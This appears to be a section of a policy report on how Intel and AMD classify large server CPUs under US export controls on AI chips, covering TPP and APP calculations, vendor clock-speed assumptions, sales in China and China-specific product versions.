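A vendor that classifies its product under 5A992.c rather than 5A992.z is treating it as not meeting the AI chip parameters. Lenovo's *Export classification notice* for one of its laptops states that buyers can re-export a 5A992.c product except to the embargoed countries in the regulations' E:1 group, which does not include China.

Intel's staff have given similar advice. In the Intel forum thread *Searchinf for trade compliance information for Xeon® D-2796TE Processor*, the user ts6 asked whether that chip, a much smaller Xeon, could go to China without limitation. An Intel moderator replied that it shouldn't be a problem because the C meant mass-market approval, and suggested confirming this with the company's classification team. That reasoning was reasonable for a small chip, but it would also clear the 6980P without anyone calculating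 its TPP.

An exporter can't rely on Intel's classification code alone. Intel calls its classification tool "strictly a recommendation to the user", doesn't warrant that its classifications are accurate, disclaims liability, and tells users to consult the regulations as well. A distributor that ships a 6980P from the United States to China is therefore responsible for its own classification, even though Intel is much better placed to know the chip's AMX clock speed and die area.

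Whether a processor can be exported can depend on the buyer as well as the processor's class. Intel says many of its processors meet the technical specifications in section 744.17 of the regulations, which restricts exports of general-purpose microprocessors for military use. Those specifications are a speed of at least 5 billion floating-point operations per second and an arithmetic unit at least 32 bits wide. Every server CPU discussed here far exceeds them.

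### Why Intel might have chosen 5A992.c

Intel may regard CPUs as outside 3A090. The entry's list of chips does not include CPUs, and Note 4 also gives this view some support. This view would explain all the listings, since Xeons would stay in 5A992.c whatever their TPP, while GPUs, which are on the list, would go in 5A992.z.

Intel may instead have calculated a TPP low enough to keep its Xeons out of both tiers. Using the base clock is enough to do this for the fourth and fifth generations. The 6980P is probably in the lower tier even at its base clock, so Intel would have needed a further assumption to exclude it.

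The assumed clock speed could be even lower. In a forum thread, the performance specialist John McCalpin tried to work out how Intel had calculated the performance figures in its export files. Intel listed the 16-core Xeon D-2776NT at 460.8 billion floating-point operations per second. At 16 operations per core per cycle, this implies a clock speed of 1.8 GHz, 14% below the listed base of 2.1 GHz. McCalpin concluded that Intel had probably used the base speed for heavy vector code, which is lower than the ordinary base speed.

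If Intel calculated TPP in a similar way, the 6980P could escape both tiers with a smaller die area:

| Clock speed used for AMX | TPP of the 6980P | Outside both tiers if its dies total more than |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 GHz (listed base) | 4,194 | 2,621 mm² |
| 1.7 GHz | 3,565 | 2,228 mm² |
| 1.4 GHz | 2,936 | 1,835 mm² |
| Below 1.14 GHz | Below 2,400 | Any plausible area |

A reduction of about 15% would be in line with the Xeon D, and 2,228 mm² is a plausible size for five large dies, so a low TPP could explain the 6980P's class. That low figure would be hard to defend, however, because the rule requires the theoretical maximum and Intel lists an all-core turbo of 3.2 GHz.

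McCalpin's other results are a reason not to infer too much from Intel's method. Intel's figure for the Xeon Platinum 8160 matched the expected calculation exactly, but its figure for the Platinum 8380 was half what McCalpin expected for AVX-512. Its figure for the Gold 5120 was twice the expected value, apparently because Intel had counted two vector units in a chip with only one.

BIS may also have privately told Intel how to classify its CPUs, or Intel may never have applied the formula to them. The second possibility seems less likely for the 6980P, which Intel launched a month after CSET published its findings about Xeons.

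Intel's listing for Diamond Rapids could help identify the reason. The top model will probably reach the stricter tier even at its base clock. If Intel still classifies it as 5A992.c, a low clock speed would be an unlikely explanation, and an exemption for CPUs or private advice from BIS would become much more likely.

Customers have had little success getting an answer. On Intel's forum, a user named YB asked whether the "regional stability" controls, which include the licence requirements for AI chips, applied to the Xeon E5-2609. Intel's support team said it could not help because it no longer supported that processor.

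### Export figures from Intel and AMD

Intel publishes performance figures for exporters, but they are for older controls. It describes its Xeon file, updated in September 2026, as listing gigaflops (billions of floating-point operations per second) and Adjusted Peak Performance (APP). The description does not mention TPP, and APP does not count AMX operations.

Intel also does not make it easy to calculate a peak rate from its specifications. It said in 2021 that it no longer provided the number of floating-point operations a processor can perform per cycle, and referred customers to its export files instead. According to McCalpin, Intel stopped documenting the clock limits for different kinds of instruction after its Skylake and Cascade Lake generations.

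A vendor has more reason to publish TPP if its customers need the figure for licence applications. Under the rules as CustomsMobile reproduced them in August 2026, an application for a 5A992.z product must state its TPP. Intel can avoid publishing TPP for its Xeons as long as it keeps classifying them as 5A992.c.

AMD's approach is similar. AMD (2026) released its first public export document for EPYC processors in April. The document gives an APP for each model but no TPP or ECCN. The 192-core EPYC 9965 has an APP of 5.391 weighted teraflops.

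A chip's APP doesn't show how close it is to the 3A090 thresholds. If each core performs 32 64-bit operations per cycle and runs at its base clock, the EPYC 9965 has an APP of about 4.1 and the Xeon 6980P about 2.5. But the EPYC's TPP is only about a fifth of the Xeon's.

AMD's document is still useful as an example of how a vendor chooses a clock speed. It doesn't state the speeds behind its figures, but dividing each APP by the number of cores, the operations per cycle and the weight of 0.3 gives a good idea of them:

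| Processor | APP | Calculation that reproduces it | Listed base / maximum boost |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPYC 9654 | 1.705 | 96 cores × 16 operations × 3.7 GHz × 0.3 | 2.4 / 3.7 GHz |
| EPYC 9965 | 5.391 | 192 cores × 48 operations × 1.95 GHz × 0.3 | 2.25 / 3.7 GHz |

The 48 operations fit a core with two 512-bit pipes for multiply-adds and two more that can only add. The add-only pipes count toward APP but not TPP. Other combinations could give 5.391, but 48 operations produce round clock speeds for most processors in the series. AMD therefore seems to have used the maximum boost for one generation and a speed 13% below the base clock for the next. Since AMD's choice of clock seems to vary within one document, under a formula the industry has used since 2006, it is not surprising that the right clock for TPP is unclear.

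The choice does not affect AMD's current position under 3A090. AMD's product page lists an all-core boost of 3.35 GHz for the EPYC 9965, which gives a TPP of about 1,317. This is a better estimate than the earlier upper limit of 1,455.

### Sales in China and the April 2025 restrictions

AMD offers its largest previous-generation server processor, the EPYC 9965, in China, which the product page includes under regional availability. A listing by the parts broker Fusion Worldwide, *100-000000976*, also offers 96 of the chips for shipment from Hong Kong. This availability is expected for a processor outside both tiers, so it is little evidence of how vendors treat CPUs above the thresholds.

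Evidence about the 6980P would be more informative but is harder to find. Intel says only that it markets its hardware worldwide and that its products could go to any country where the law does not restrict them. Together with the 5A992.c listing, this suggests Intel sees no general barrier to selling the 6980P in China, but it doesn't show that Chinese customers have bought it.

In April 2025, the US government required licences for several accelerators that were outside the existing controls or that vendors had adapted to comply with them. TrendForce's *Intel Reportedly Faces New U.S. AI Chip Crackdown on China* (2025) lists Intel's Gaudi series, Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308, but no CPUs. AMD told investors in a filing that the restrictions could cost it up to $800 million. Evertiq's *AMD braces for potential $800 million hit from US export controls* (2025) describes the filing as concerning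 the MI308. China accounted for more than 24% of AMD's revenue in 2024, so AMD would have had good reason to mention a licence requirement for its EPYC server CPUs as well.

Intel reportedly told Chinese clients that an AI chip needed a licence if it reached any of three bandwidth limits. Large server CPUs come surprisingly close to one of them:

| Bandwidth (GB/s) | Reported limit | Xeon 6980P | EPYC 9965 |
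|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 1,400 | 845 | 614 |
| Input and output | 1,100 | 768 | 1,024 |
| Both together | 1,700 | 1,613 | 1,638 |

The input and output figures for the CPUs count PCI Express traffic in both directions. The 6980P also has separate links to a second processor, which would take it over the combined limit if they were included. Diamond Rapids' memory bandwidth of up to 1,600 GB per second would exceed the memory limit. Nevertheless, Intel appears to have described the requirement as applying to AI chips, and the reports don't suggest that Intel applied the limits to Xeons. These restrictions could therefore also depend on whether a CPU with matrix engines counts as an AI chip.

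### Versions made for China

CSET forecast that vendors would disable matrix engines on CPUs for China, but this does not seem to have happened by December 2026. This is only weak evidence against the forecast, because Intel has little reason to remove AMX from a processor it already considers exportable.

Intel has adapted its accelerators for the Chinese market. In a January 2023 product brief, it describes the Data Center GPU Max 1450 as "PRC import friendly". The Max 1450 has the same 128 cores and 128 GB of memory as the Max 1550, and Intel lists the speed of its link ports as 26.5 GB per second. Tom's Hardware's *Intel Launches Cut-Down AI Accelerator Gaudi 2 for Chinese Market* reports that Intel also reduced the links between accelerators in a Chinese version of Gaudi 2.

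Slower links would not lower a Xeon's score under the current export test, because the test does not count link speed. To lower the score, Intel would have to disable AMX, remove cores or limit the clock speed.

Intel could have private models made for individual large cloud companies, since these might never appear in its public catalogue. It lists several Xeon 6+ models with an extra C in their names, such as the 6971E+C, but these are unlikely to be the kind of chip CSET had in mind. They belong to a family with only efficiency cores, which have no AMX to disable, and the 6971E+C has a higher listed clock speed than the ordinary 6971E+ (2.6 GHz instead of 2.3 GHz).
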